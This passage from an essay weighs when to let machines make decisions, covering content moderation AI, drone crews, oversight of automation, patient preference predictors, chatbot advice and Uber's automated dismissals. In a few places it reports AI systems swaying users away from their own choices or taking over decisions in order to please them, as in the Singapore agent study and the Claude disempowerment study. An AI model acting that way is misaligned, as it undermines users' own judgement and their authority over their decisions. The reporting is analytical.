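Roboticists make their own version of Moor's argument when they say robots should do work that is "dull, dirty and dangerous". It is unclear who coined the phrase, but robotics papers have used it since 1981, and much more often since 2008. Military planners helped to spread it. The US Defense Department's 2005 roadmap for unmanned aircraft gave examples of each kind of mission. Its dull example was the 30-hour round trips that bomber crews flew from Missouri to Serbia in the Kosovo war. Dirty missions included collecting samples from the clouds of nuclear tests, which the military did with unmanned planes in the 1940s. The roadmap classed reconnaissance over defended territory as dangerous.

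Few people who use the slogan are this specific. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026) examined 919 robotics papers from 1980 to 2024 that contained the phrase. Only 25 of them (2.7%) defined any of the three words, and only 80 (8.7%) named a job that qualified, most often pilot, soldier or farmer. Others gave broad examples such as "industrial manufacturing" and "space exploration", which are nearly the same two that Moor gave.

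Nakajima and colleagues took their definitions from social science. Dangerous work causes injury or a risk of harm, and dull work is repetitive and gives the worker little autonomy. Dirty work carries a stigma, which can be physical, as with handling garbage, or moral, as with collecting debts. The public benefits from dirty work, while the people who do it bear the stigma. By this definition of dirty work, the slogan already covers some of the morally painful decisions that Moor left out.

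Injury statistics can be an unreliable guide to which jobs are dangerous. Some studies estimate that official databases miss up to 70% of injuries at work. Workers may be afraid to report an injury or unable to afford time off, or they may not connect an illness with their job. Rates for small occupations also vary a lot from year to year. Very few people train elephants, so a couple of deaths can make it look like one of the deadliest jobs in the country, although in most years no trainer dies.

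Refuse collection meets all three criteria. In the United States, collectors suffer injuries and illnesses at 3.6 times the national rate. The public gives the job a prestige score of 34 out of 100. Among collectors, 57% say they make repetitive motions continually, and only 39% say they are free to set their own tasks, priorities or goals. But collectors also tell researchers they enjoy the variety of the work, the company of their crew and the people they meet on their routes.

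A US safety agency recommends garbage trucks with a mechanical arm, which spare workers' backs. The driver sits alone in the cab and lifts the bins with a joystick. Nakajima and colleagues point out that this makes the job safer but takes away much of the variety and companionship. The trucks thus reduce danger but add to boredom, whereas Moor mentioned the two together, as if a machine would relieve both. Collectors are better placed than a roboticist to judge whether the change leaves them better off.

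### Content moderation

Content moderators decide whether posts on social media break a platform's rules. Their work is a hard test for Moor's argument because it is repetitive and harms the worker but also requires a lot of judgement. Lynda Ouazar, who worked for TikTok for three years, said the material she had to look at included terrorism, rape, self-harm, animal abuse and the sexual exploitation of children (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*).

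Such work can do serious damage. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that in December 2024 lawyers in Nairobi gave a court medical reports on more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts. The head of mental health services at a large public hospital had diagnosed them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. He made the diagnoses for a lawsuit against Facebook's owner, Meta, and the outsourcing company Samasource. They show that the burden can be far greater than the tedium Moor had in mind, although they can't establish how common PTSD is among moderators.

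By 2026 machines were doing most of this work at TikTok. The company removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter, according to IT-Online, and automated systems detected and took down 178 million of them, or about 97%.

In March 2026 Meta announced that its most advanced AI systems would take over work "better-suited to technology, like repetitive reviews of graphic content", while people would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals from users whose accounts it had disabled (Meta, 2026). Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* describes the 90% target more narrowly, as covering review requests for some types of content by the end of the year. It also reports that Meta expects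 to save billions of dollars a year, though the company says its reason is quality.

### Did moderation get worse?

Meta says that in its tests the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. If that is right, Moor's bargain isn't needed here.

Meta's published figures are consistent with this, though they cover all its moderation, not only the new systems. The earlier figures for correct removals come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and the rest of the table comes from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Prevalence is the estimated share of all views that went to the named type of content.

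| Measure | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removals that were correct | more than 90% | about 91% |
| Instagram removals that were correct | more than 87% | about 92% |
| Prevalence of nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

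Wrongful removals did not become more common, and on Instagram they seem to have become rarer. Meta attributes the fall in nudity on Facebook to language models and the rise in violent content to world events. However, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company was starting to use AI to measure prevalence too, and the change would affect its next reports. Some of the difference between the two columns may come from the new way of measuring. An AI that measures prevalence could also miss the same posts that the AI removing content misses.

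TikTok's error rate looks lower. Social Media Today reports that the company confirmed as correct 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025. TikTok (2025) had claimed 99.2% accuracy for the first half of that year, but that figure covered its moderation systems as a whole, so the two figures do not establish a decline. Worldwide, TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, equal to 4.8% of the number it removed. At this scale even a very accurate system makes millions of mistakes, though most of them probably do little harm.

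Meta's staff have a lower opinion of its moderation AI than the company's tests would suggest. In November 2026, employees told The Guardian that the AI misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it should leave alone (Harrison Dupré, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). They also described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and said users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected.

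The staff and the company could both be right, because an average can hide large differences between users. Suppose that human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 in widely spoken languages and 10 in less common ones. If an AI makes 20% fewer mistakes in the first group and 50% more in the second, it makes 72 + 15 = 87 mistakes, which is 13% fewer overall. Real systems may have this problem. Tech-ish reports that witnesses told Kenya's parliament that TikTok quickly removes abuse in English but often misses harassment in Kikuyu, Dholuo and other Kenyan languages. Lenman's objection to policies that save more people by putting a minority at greater risk would also apply here. But Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. Even if the new systems are weak in some of the added languages, they may protect people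 better than no system would.

### Trying to appeal

The available figures on appeals mix machines' decisions with people's, so they don't show exactly where the machines go wrong. Pingen reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that platforms in the EU overturned about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested with them. Users can then go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,000 rulings from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre's staff disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where they could look at the content. People mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, so neither percentage is an error rate for moderation in general.

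One of those cases shows how much judgement the work can require. A Czech photographer posted an artistic nude on Facebook with the nipples blurred, as Meta's rules require, and Meta removed it anyway. The Appeals Centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so about three months after the photographer complained.

The Appeals Centre received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspended accounts, but platforms supplied the content it needed to decide fewer than 150 of them. In the other cases, the platforms said they couldn't find the content, sent something of little use, or disputed that they had to send it. The centre then ruled for the user by default, but its rulings do not bind the platforms. Somebody who earns a living through an account may therefore lose the account without learning which post was the problem. This failure to give reasons matters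 more than a slightly higher error rate would, and a platform could fix it whether people or machines make the first decision.

Other evidence is more ambiguous. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The group counts the cases it knows about, so some of the increase may come from more people reporting to it. Some Meta employees suggested that an opaque AI can obscure who made a contentious decision. If Meta used AI for that purpose, it would be doing what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering. The company denies any political bias.

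### Who looks at the worst material now?

When AI replaces moderators, it spares them from watching harmful videos, but they lose their jobs. TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, and some of those it dismissed are opposing the layoffs. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes further layoffs in Ireland and Spain, where the companies are also moving part of the work elsewhere. In Kenya, a firm dismissed more than 1,000 workers in April 2026 after losing a contract with Meta, according to a news report that Heyworth cites in *Wellbeing in Crisis*. These workers did not choose to leave, and giving their work to a machine will not cure those who already have PTSD.

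The machines also learned from people. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained its language models partly on decisions human reviewers had made in appeals. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* reports that workers in Kenya suffered serious psychological harm from both moderating the platforms and training the algorithms that run them. Nakajima and colleagues warn that automation can create such hidden labour, which they call "ghost work".

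Training a model probably exposes fewer people to this material than moderation did, because a model that has learned from one labelled video can recognise thousands like it. But people will still have to label new material as slang, tactics and atrocities change. If the platforms give this work to subcontractors in poor countries, as they did with moderation, the worst of the burden will fall on people with few other options. A company that claims to have spared its moderators should be able to say how many people now label this material, for how many hours a day, and what care they get.

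The technology writer Nick Heer, in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026), thinks Meta has no good option, since human moderation traumatises people and AI moderation eliminates jobs and weakens accountability. He attributes this partly to the company's decision to grow so large. A platform could limit live video or the reach of new accounts so that people and machines have less to remove, much as a factory could redesign a production line before replacing the inspector.

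Platforms could also divide the work according to what it does to the moderator. Recognising a video of child abuse is terrible for a person but seldom requires fine distinctions, so the case for using a machine is very strong, even if it is somewhat less accurate. The case is much weaker for deciding whether a joke about a politician is satire or a threat, which requires judgement but rarely distresses anyone. Some posts would be hard to assign under any such division, such as footage of a massacre that is both traumatic to watch and evidence of a crime. Meta announced roughly this division in March, and the staff who talk of skeleton teams are complaining that the cuts have gone well beyond it.

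### Out of danger but still watching

Military drones and robots at hazardous sites protect people by letting them work from a distance. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down in 2011, remotely controlled robots have inspected places where the radiation would kill a person. Factory robots also appear to prevent injuries. In the United States, workplaces with more exposure to industrial robots had fewer work injuries between 2005 and 2011.

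Robots can also bring new dangers. *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker*, a blog post from the US public health agency CDC, warns that extreme temperatures or poor sensing in bad weather can make a service robot respond wrongly and hurt somebody nearby. Employers should subtract such injuries when they count how many a robot prevents.

Drone crews' work is safe but still unpleasant. They may watch one house for days with nothing happening, and in a 2006 survey most US Predator pilots reported at least moderate boredom. Then they may have to kill someone they have been watching and look at the bodies afterwards. The lack of feedback that worried Lifton is less of a problem here, because a drone's camera shows its crew more than a bomber pilot saw. Crews also go home to their families after each shift, without the comradeship or clear break that a deployment provides.

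The US Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle and his colleagues surveyed 1,084 drone operators and reported in 2014 that 4.3% had symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD, compared with 10% to 18% of troops returning from deployment. Distance therefore seems to protect people somewhat, but many of those troops had been in far more danger than an ordinary pilot, so pilots of crewed aircraft are a better comparison. In 2013 the military health researchers Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found that drone pilots and other Air Force pilots had similar rates of mental health diagnoses, after adjusting for age and other differences. Pilots in both groups may hide their symptoms because a diagnosis can end a flying career.

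In Chappelle's surveys, operators blamed much of their stress on long hours, rotating shifts and a shortage of staff. An air force could reduce these burdens by hiring more people, without letting a machine decide anything. Combat distress is harder to relieve because part of it comes from deciding to kill, and the pilot still has to make that decision even though the drone keeps her out of danger.

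Drones are not a direct test of Moor's bargain either, because a person still makes the decisions. As in Pakistan, whether those decisions got worse depends on whether one compares a drone strike with an attack by a crewed aircraft or with no attack.

### The dull job that automation creates

When a machine makes the decisions, employers often keep somebody to watch it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the ironies of automation. She argued that designers replace people because they consider them unreliable, then rely on a person to notice when the machine fails and take over. That person waits through long periods when nothing happens, then has to handle an emergency with little practice. The better the machine works, the less practice the person gets, so Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training.

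People are bad at this kind of watching even when they try hard. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signs of submarines. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and to respond when it occasionally made a double step. After about half an hour, they missed noticeably more of the double steps. Bainbridge cited such research as evidence that nobody can effectively watch a screen on which almost nothing happens for hours.

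Automation can replace a task with a duller one, sometimes with fatal consequences. When a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, its safety operator's job was to watch the road and brake if the car did not. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. US accident investigators blamed her inattention, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent the complacency that such a job tends to produce. She bore most of the blame, later pleading guilty to endangerment and receiving probation, while Uber faced no criminal charge.

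Anyone weighing the relief against the machine's mistakes should also consider the new job of supervising the machine. In the production line example, relieving the inspector's tedium justified using a machine that made slightly more mistakes. If he spends the same eight hours watching the machine inspect parts, he may be just as bored as before, and then nothing makes up for the extra mistakes. If he watches ten machines at once, nine other inspectors are spared the work, but he has less attention for each machine. The public may also be unaware of the people who supervise machines. Nakajima and colleagues mention the technicians who remotely help driverless cars that get stuck, whom few people outside the companies knew about.

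A designer might deal with poor attention by giving the overseer less to decide. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second flights that ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and then had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe and left four, two or one. In the first nine flights, it always left the right action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before rating their own responsibility.

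People with one option decided faster and made better decisions than the other groups, which is unsurprising, since the AI had in effect chosen for them. They also felt less responsible for the crash, less like its cause and less able to have foreseen what would happen, but they did not hold the AI's developer more responsible. The groups with two, four or six options did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how responsible they felt.

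Faas and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that designers can apparently remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. The accuracy results are more troubling, because supervision improved only when overseers had no options left to choose between, and it is unclear what they contributed at that point. They could still reject the AI's option, but this was hardly a serious alternative, since it would not have saved the drone, and they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. An employer who set up oversight this way would have a person nominally responsible for decisions the machine made.

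The experiment did not test boredom. Its participants watched for a few minutes, something went wrong every time, and their written answers showed that they were paying attention. A real overseer might sit through a thousand safe flights before the first emergency, and would probably perform worse than these people did. The AI would also not always be right.

Employers can make the watching less dull. At many airports, software inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, which regularly gives screeners something to find and lets supervisors learn how often screeners miss them. A hospital or a social media company could mix known mistakes into the decisions its reviewers check, and rotate reviewers before their attention fades. This takes extra staff and paid hours, which the employer often bought the machine to save.

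## Hard personal choices: deciding for a sick relative and asking a chatbot what to do

Moderators and drone crews face distressing decisions at work, while other people face one when a parent has a stroke and a doctor asks whether to keep the ventilator running. A surrogate decides for a patient who cannot. In many countries, surrogates must use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen, even if they themselves would prefer something else.

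Danaher's physician had to weigh one patient's life against another's. A surrogate only has to judge whether the patient would have wanted the treatment. This narrower task suits a machine better because it usually has a right answer. Researchers can therefore study how often relatives get the answer right, as well as how hard the decision is on them.

### What deciding does to relatives

In *Systematic Review*, Wendler and Rid (2011) reviewed 40 studies of surrogates, people who make medical decisions for someone else. The studies covered 2,854 surrogates, who had mostly made end-of-life decisions, and at least a third of them suffered emotionally as a result, according to HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden*. The distress often lasted for months and sometimes for years. The most common effects were stress, guilt and doubt about whether they had chosen rightly.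 But nine studies also found benefits, such as satisfaction at having helped the patient, as Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate* reports.

Later research has not settled how much of the distress comes from deciding and how much from watching someone die. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, a study of surrogates in intensive care, describes them as at high risk of long-term anxiety, depression and PTSD, but says only that making the decisions may be part of the cause. Attempts to support them have had disappointing results. *Care intervention on psychological outcomes among patients admitted to intensive care unit* describes a review of 13 trials, some involving ethics or palliative care specialists, that found no consistent reduction in anxiety, depression or PTSD. If much of the distress is grief, a machine that helps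 with the decision will not remove it.

Wendler and Rid found that knowing which treatment the patient would have wanted eased surrogates' burden more often than anything else. Many surrogates, however, have to guess what the patient would have wanted.

### How often relatives guess right

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that surrogates predict patients' wishes correctly about 68% of the time. The figure comes from 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked patients what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, such as a coma with little hope of recovery, and separately asked the surrogates to guess the patients' answers.

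Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate at predicting his wishes than next of kin assigned by law, and surrogates who had discussed those wishes with him were no more accurate than those who had not. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate. Discussing the patient's wishes may therefore make a daughter surer of her choice without making it more accurate.

Surrogates do better than chance, since tossing a coin would get only about half of these yes-or-no questions right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* is too harsh in claiming otherwise. Its better point is that roughly 30% of patients change their own preferences unpredictably, so even a perfect record of what a man wanted last year might not match what he would want now.

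Hospitals also fail to act on wishes they could have known. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which the orders in patients' medical records matched their stated preferences only 30.2% of the time. Patients whose orders did not match needed someone to read and follow what they had said, which is a different problem from predicting their wishes.

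### Predicting from similar people

A patient preference predictor is a program that estimates which treatment a patient would have chosen. Shalowitz and colleagues sketched one in 2007, and Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, developed the idea into a formal proposal. It would work in five steps:

1. Researchers survey a large number of people about their age, education, religion and other characteristics, and ask what treatment they would want in various medical situations.
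2. A statistical model works out which characteristics go with which preferences.
3. When a patient can no longer decide, a doctor enters his characteristics, his illness and his likely condition after treatment.
4. The program estimates how likely he is to want the treatment.
5. The doctor and the surrogate consider this estimate along with anything else they know about him.

Suppose a 70-year-old man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia. If the program reports that 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics in his condition, his family has fairly strong evidence that he would too.

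Shalowitz and colleagues had too little data to build this, so they tested a much cruder rule that ignored the patient's characteristics. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance that he could reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the comparison used easier situations. Many of the descriptions also gave no exact odds, so the researchers had to assume that the patient would refuse when they read a phrase like "unlikely".

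A rule that gives every patient in the same situation the same answer is wrong about everyone who doesn't share the common preference. In one national survey, 75% of American adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A program that assumes this of everybody is wrong about the other 25%. Members of some religious and cultural groups are more likely to be in that minority, and a relative who shares the patient's faith might well judge his wishes correctly. As with content moderation in less common languages, two methods can have the same average accuracy but be wrong about different people.

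Better data should reduce this problem. A first attempt, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (September 2025), used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. The researchers trained three models. One used only demographic data, another used facts that a hospital would probably have on file, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. They trained each model on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on everyone.

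The best accuracy was 70.6%. All three models, including the one that used only demographic facts, predicted people's wishes better than those people's partners did. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with the usual 68%, because the models and the partners predicted the same people's answers. Still, even the best model was wrong about almost three people in ten, and the models covered only one treatment.

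### Predicting from the patient's own words

Some philosophers object that a prediction from other people's answers does not respect the patient, however accurate it is. A man may have had his own reasons for refusing antibiotics, which would not include his education or date of birth. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a form of prediction meant to answer this objection. While the person is well, he agrees to supply material about himself, such as his writing, recorded conversations with his doctor or a long interview about his values. Developers then fine-tune a large language model on this material, training it further so that its answers resemble his. If he loses the ability to decide, someone describes his medical situation to the model and asks what he would want.

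Earp and colleagues have not yet completed and tested a prototype, but they cite an experiment in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and had language models imitate them. The imitations answered a general social survey with about 85% accuracy, and Earp and colleagues say that 85% accuracy about medical wishes would be much better than most surrogates manage.

The two numbers measure different things, because the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If, hypothetically, people repeated 80% of their answers, a model with a score of 85% would match 0.85 × 80% = 68% of them, the same as the usual figure for surrogates. The survey also asked about social attitudes, and someone's views on immigration may be easier to infer from an interview than their wishes about a feeding tube. Language models' answers can also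 change with the politeness or wording of the question.

Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that would avoid some of these problems. The model could draft an advance directive, a document that records a person's wishes about future treatment, and he could correct it while he is still able to. His family would later read his own decision, which the program had only helped to write down.

### Fifteen people train an agent

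For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) held workshops in Singapore where 15 people aged 41 to 68 tried out an AI agent that might one day speak for them. Each participant chose the activities and goals that mattered most to them and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable illness to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagreed, and decided whether they would want CPR in each.

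The agent, which ran on the language model GPT-4o, gave its own recommendation and reasons only after a participant had decided. The participant then said whether she agreed and what the agent had missed, and her comments went into the instructions for the next round.

Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions, or 86.7%. But in nine of those 65, the agent had recommended the opposite of what participants had just chosen, and they changed their minds and agreed with it. The agent matched people's first choices in only 56 cases, or about 75%. Giving everyone the more popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53. This comparison slightly favors the simple rule, because the more popular answer is known only after people have chosen, but it suggests that the personal information added little.

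The nine reversals could mean that the agent helped people understand their own values, or that it talked them out of what they wanted. In the second case, a patient in a coma could not notice or object. One woman said the agent gave her words for what she was feeling. Another participant complained that it was too agreeable and should have challenged him more.

Several participants liked the idea because of their families. One man recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. A widow chose CPR in most scenarios, although she doubted it would work, so that her children would know somebody had tried. Another woman suggested an agent could spare the children such a decision. But a man who had accepted four of the agent's recommendations still thought a decision about life support was too painful for a machine and that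 "the bot cannot make it".

### A prediction is not a decision

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that substituted judgment combines a factual question about what the patient would have chosen with the moral claim that people ought to follow that choice. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

Even the factual part involves some moral judgment. Suppose a woman would have refused a drip because she was terrified of needles, though she badly wanted to live. Earp and colleagues think a predictor should follow her deeper values rather than her phobia. That seems right for needles, but it is harder to say whether a fear of dependence is a phobia or a value. Somebody has to decide which of a person's wishes are deep. Moor wanted people to keep decisions about basic values for themselves, but the patient can no longer make them.

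Shalowitz and colleagues describe three ways to use a prediction. It could inform the surrogate, it could replace her, or people could state in advance whether they want a relative or a program to decide. The third has the advantage that the patient makes the choice himself, and because the decision belongs to him, he can delegate it to a machine. A daughter who hands it to a program gives away a power she holds on his behalf, and he may have wanted her in particular to use it.

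Earp and colleagues want the first arrangement, in which relatives and doctors remain responsible. It is unclear how much relief this would bring, since Steffel's participants were less willing to hand a choice to someone else when they would still be officially responsible for it. But surrogates are also burdened by doubt about whether they did what the patient wanted, and a good prediction could reduce that doubt while leaving the decision with them.

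Critics worry that the program could also make things worse, because relatives who disagree with it will feel that they have to prove it wrong. A daughter who remembers her father saying he would fight to the end may hesitate to insist on treatment if the program predicts that 80% of men like him would refuse it. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that families could decline to see the prediction. They also hope that disagreement might reveal when a surrogate is following her own wishes or thinking about money. They accept that such conflicts could be stressful, and want researchers to test this.

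Surveys do not settle who should make the final decision, partly because most offer only people as options, not computers. *Families’ Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making* asked 60 relatives in Japan how they would like to share decisions with a doctor. The largest group, 43.3%, wanted to decide on equal terms. Another 26.7% wanted to decide after hearing the doctor's opinion, and 25% wanted the doctor to decide after hearing theirs. Only three people wanted the doctor or the relative to decide alone. Relatives like these might welcome another source of advice, but few seem to want to give up the decision altogether.

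Patients differ more on who should decide. *Family dynamics in a multi-ethnic Asian society* surveyed older people with kidney disease who could still decide for themselves. Of these, 38% wanted the final say alone, 36% wanted to share it, and 26% would leave it entirely to their family, their doctor or both. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* reports that most older Korean and Japanese adults preferred to leave medical decisions to their families. If a patient wants their family to decide, a program that overruled the family would go against the patient's wishes even if it guessed the right treatment.

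*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* says that earlier research found strong support among patients for using programs to predict their preferences, though people can support using a prediction without wanting it to be final. The case for letting a program decide is strongest for patients who have nobody to speak for them. Six of the 15 people in Singapore could not name anyone they would trust to do so. If one of them lost the ability to decide, and a program didn't make the choice, a doctor or official who had never met them might have to.

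### What people ask chatbots to decide

Surrogates face a decision that somebody has to make for the patient. People who ask a chatbot whether to leave a husband or forgive a sister could decide for themselves, but some would prefer not to make the decision.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, another Claude model read and rated the conversations.

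The study calls a conversation potentially disempowering if it could lead a user to believe false things, adopt value judgments that are not really her own, or act against her values. The last two dangers arise when she hands over a judgment or a decision. A user who sometimes asks for Claude's opinion about values but keeps her own authority counts as a mild case. Someone who regularly treats it as the judge of right and wrong is a moderate case, and someone who systematically leaves moral judgment to it is a severe one. The scale for decisions runs from asking whether to send a message now to handing over many choices in different parts of life. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates:

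| What the user handed over | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low partly because so many people use Claude for programming. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with under 1% in software development. The rates are also approximate. Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against human ones and found that over 95% were within one level. But the scale has only four levels, and one level is the difference between asking for an opinion and regularly deferring to it.

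In most of these cases Claude did not push its views on users. They asked it whether they were wrong, what to do and what to write, and seldom argued with the answers. Some came back dozens of times to ask what to send a romantic interest next. Sharma and colleagues think deferring to others becomes disempowering when it leads people away from the truth or their own values. They do not think it is bad in itself, since children defer to parents and patients to doctors.

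Users had rated a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations. They gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, but less often than average when they appeared to have acted against their values or adopted a judgment that was not their own. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me".

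This contrast is less informative than it looks. The researchers identified such cases largely by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret something will tend to rate it badly. That method would miss someone who sent Claude's message and saved her marriage, as well as someone who regretted sending it but never returned to say so. The high ratings are more useful evidence, because they suggest that training a chatbot to please users in the moment may teach it to take over decisions when it should ask what the user thinks.

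Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common among the rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether people had begun to rely on Claude more or different people had begun to leave ratings.

### Does an AI's advice count for as much as a person's?

Experiments can show what people would have done without advice, which conversation records cannot. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) reports four experiments at the University of Regensburg that compared advice from an AI with advice from a person, beginning with nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Advice to follow a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, made people more likely to follow it. Advice to do whatever had the best overall result had little effect. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference.

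The second experiment used 20 everyday dilemmas, and both selfish and unselfish advice changed what people chose. In the third, participants heard from an AI and a person at the same time. Participants mostly followed the advice when the two advisers agreed. When the advisers disagreed, participants went by what the advice was and how helpful it seemed, regardless of who gave it. In the last experiment, participants decided first and then received advice. Many changed their minds when the advice opposed their choice, again to a similar extent whether it came from the AI or the person. Wolff concludes that people use moral advice as a shortcut that saves effort.

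*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) seems to contradict this. Across four studies, the 2,604 participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, and even those who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with it more often in future. But Myers and Everett mainly asked what people thought of the adviser, while Wolff measured what people chose after hearing the advice. Somebody can distrust a chatbot and still find its argument convincing. If so, telling users that the advice comes from a machine will do little to protect them from bad advice.

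### Asking for advice and handing over the choice

Neither Wolff's participants nor most of Claude's users gave a machine the power to decide. They read its answer and then acted themselves, like a physician who consults MYCIN and then writes the prescription. But people who act for themselves can still hand over a choice, depending on how they use the answer. For example, a woman might ask whether to skip her brother's wedding. If the answer makes her realize she had forgotten how their mother would feel, and she changes her mind for that reason, she has taken advice. She has handed over the choice if she stays at home simply because the chatbot said she could.

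She can check which of the two she is doing by trying to defend the choice without mentioning the chatbot. If she decides before she asks, as the participants in Singapore had to, she can at least see when its answer has changed her mind. Deciding first would not stop the answer from influencing her, as Wolff's last experiment found, but advice is supposed to change her mind if it gives her a good reason.

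Letting a chatbot make a personal choice also differs from using a program to predict a patient's wishes. A surrogate who follows a good prediction is trying to carry out her father's wishes, and the program may predict them better than she can. A man who lets a chatbot decide whether to apologize to his wife, and then sends the apology it wrote, is supposed to be telling her what he thinks. The message may be kinder than anything he would have written, but she will learn very little from it about whether he is sorry.

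## Organisations that let machines choose whom to dismiss or attack

When a company lets software choose whom to dismiss, or an army lets it choose whom to attack, the consequences fall on other people, whereas a woman who lets a chatbot decide whether she leaves her husband bears the consequences herself. The organisation may also gain if nobody in it appears to have made the choice.

Moor warned that it is "far too easy" to justify a decision by saying "the computer says so". In his layoff example, the computer only applied a seniority rule, so somebody else must have chosen the rule and the size of the cut. Moor thought people using a computer might mislead others about what it had done, and might also trust its output too uncritically themselves. This worried him all the more because computers already made part of the decision whether to launch nuclear missiles. These problems need different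 remedies, because a law can make a firm tell its employees what a program did, but that won't help a manager who sincerely believes a program's incorrect output.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

Some of the best-documented automated dismissals come from Uber, which can dismiss a driver by deactivating their account. Drivers challenged deactivations under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. The drivers therefore had to argue that no person had really made the decision to dismiss them.

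Four of the drivers had lost their accounts for alleged fraud. According to the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of a risk team were then involved. The two had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling. The Amsterdam court held that because these employees made the final decision, the deactivations were not automated.

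In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court held that human monitoring of such decisions has to be meaningful, and that Uber had not shown that its team in Kraków did "much more than a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no example of the team talking to a blocked driver and using the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

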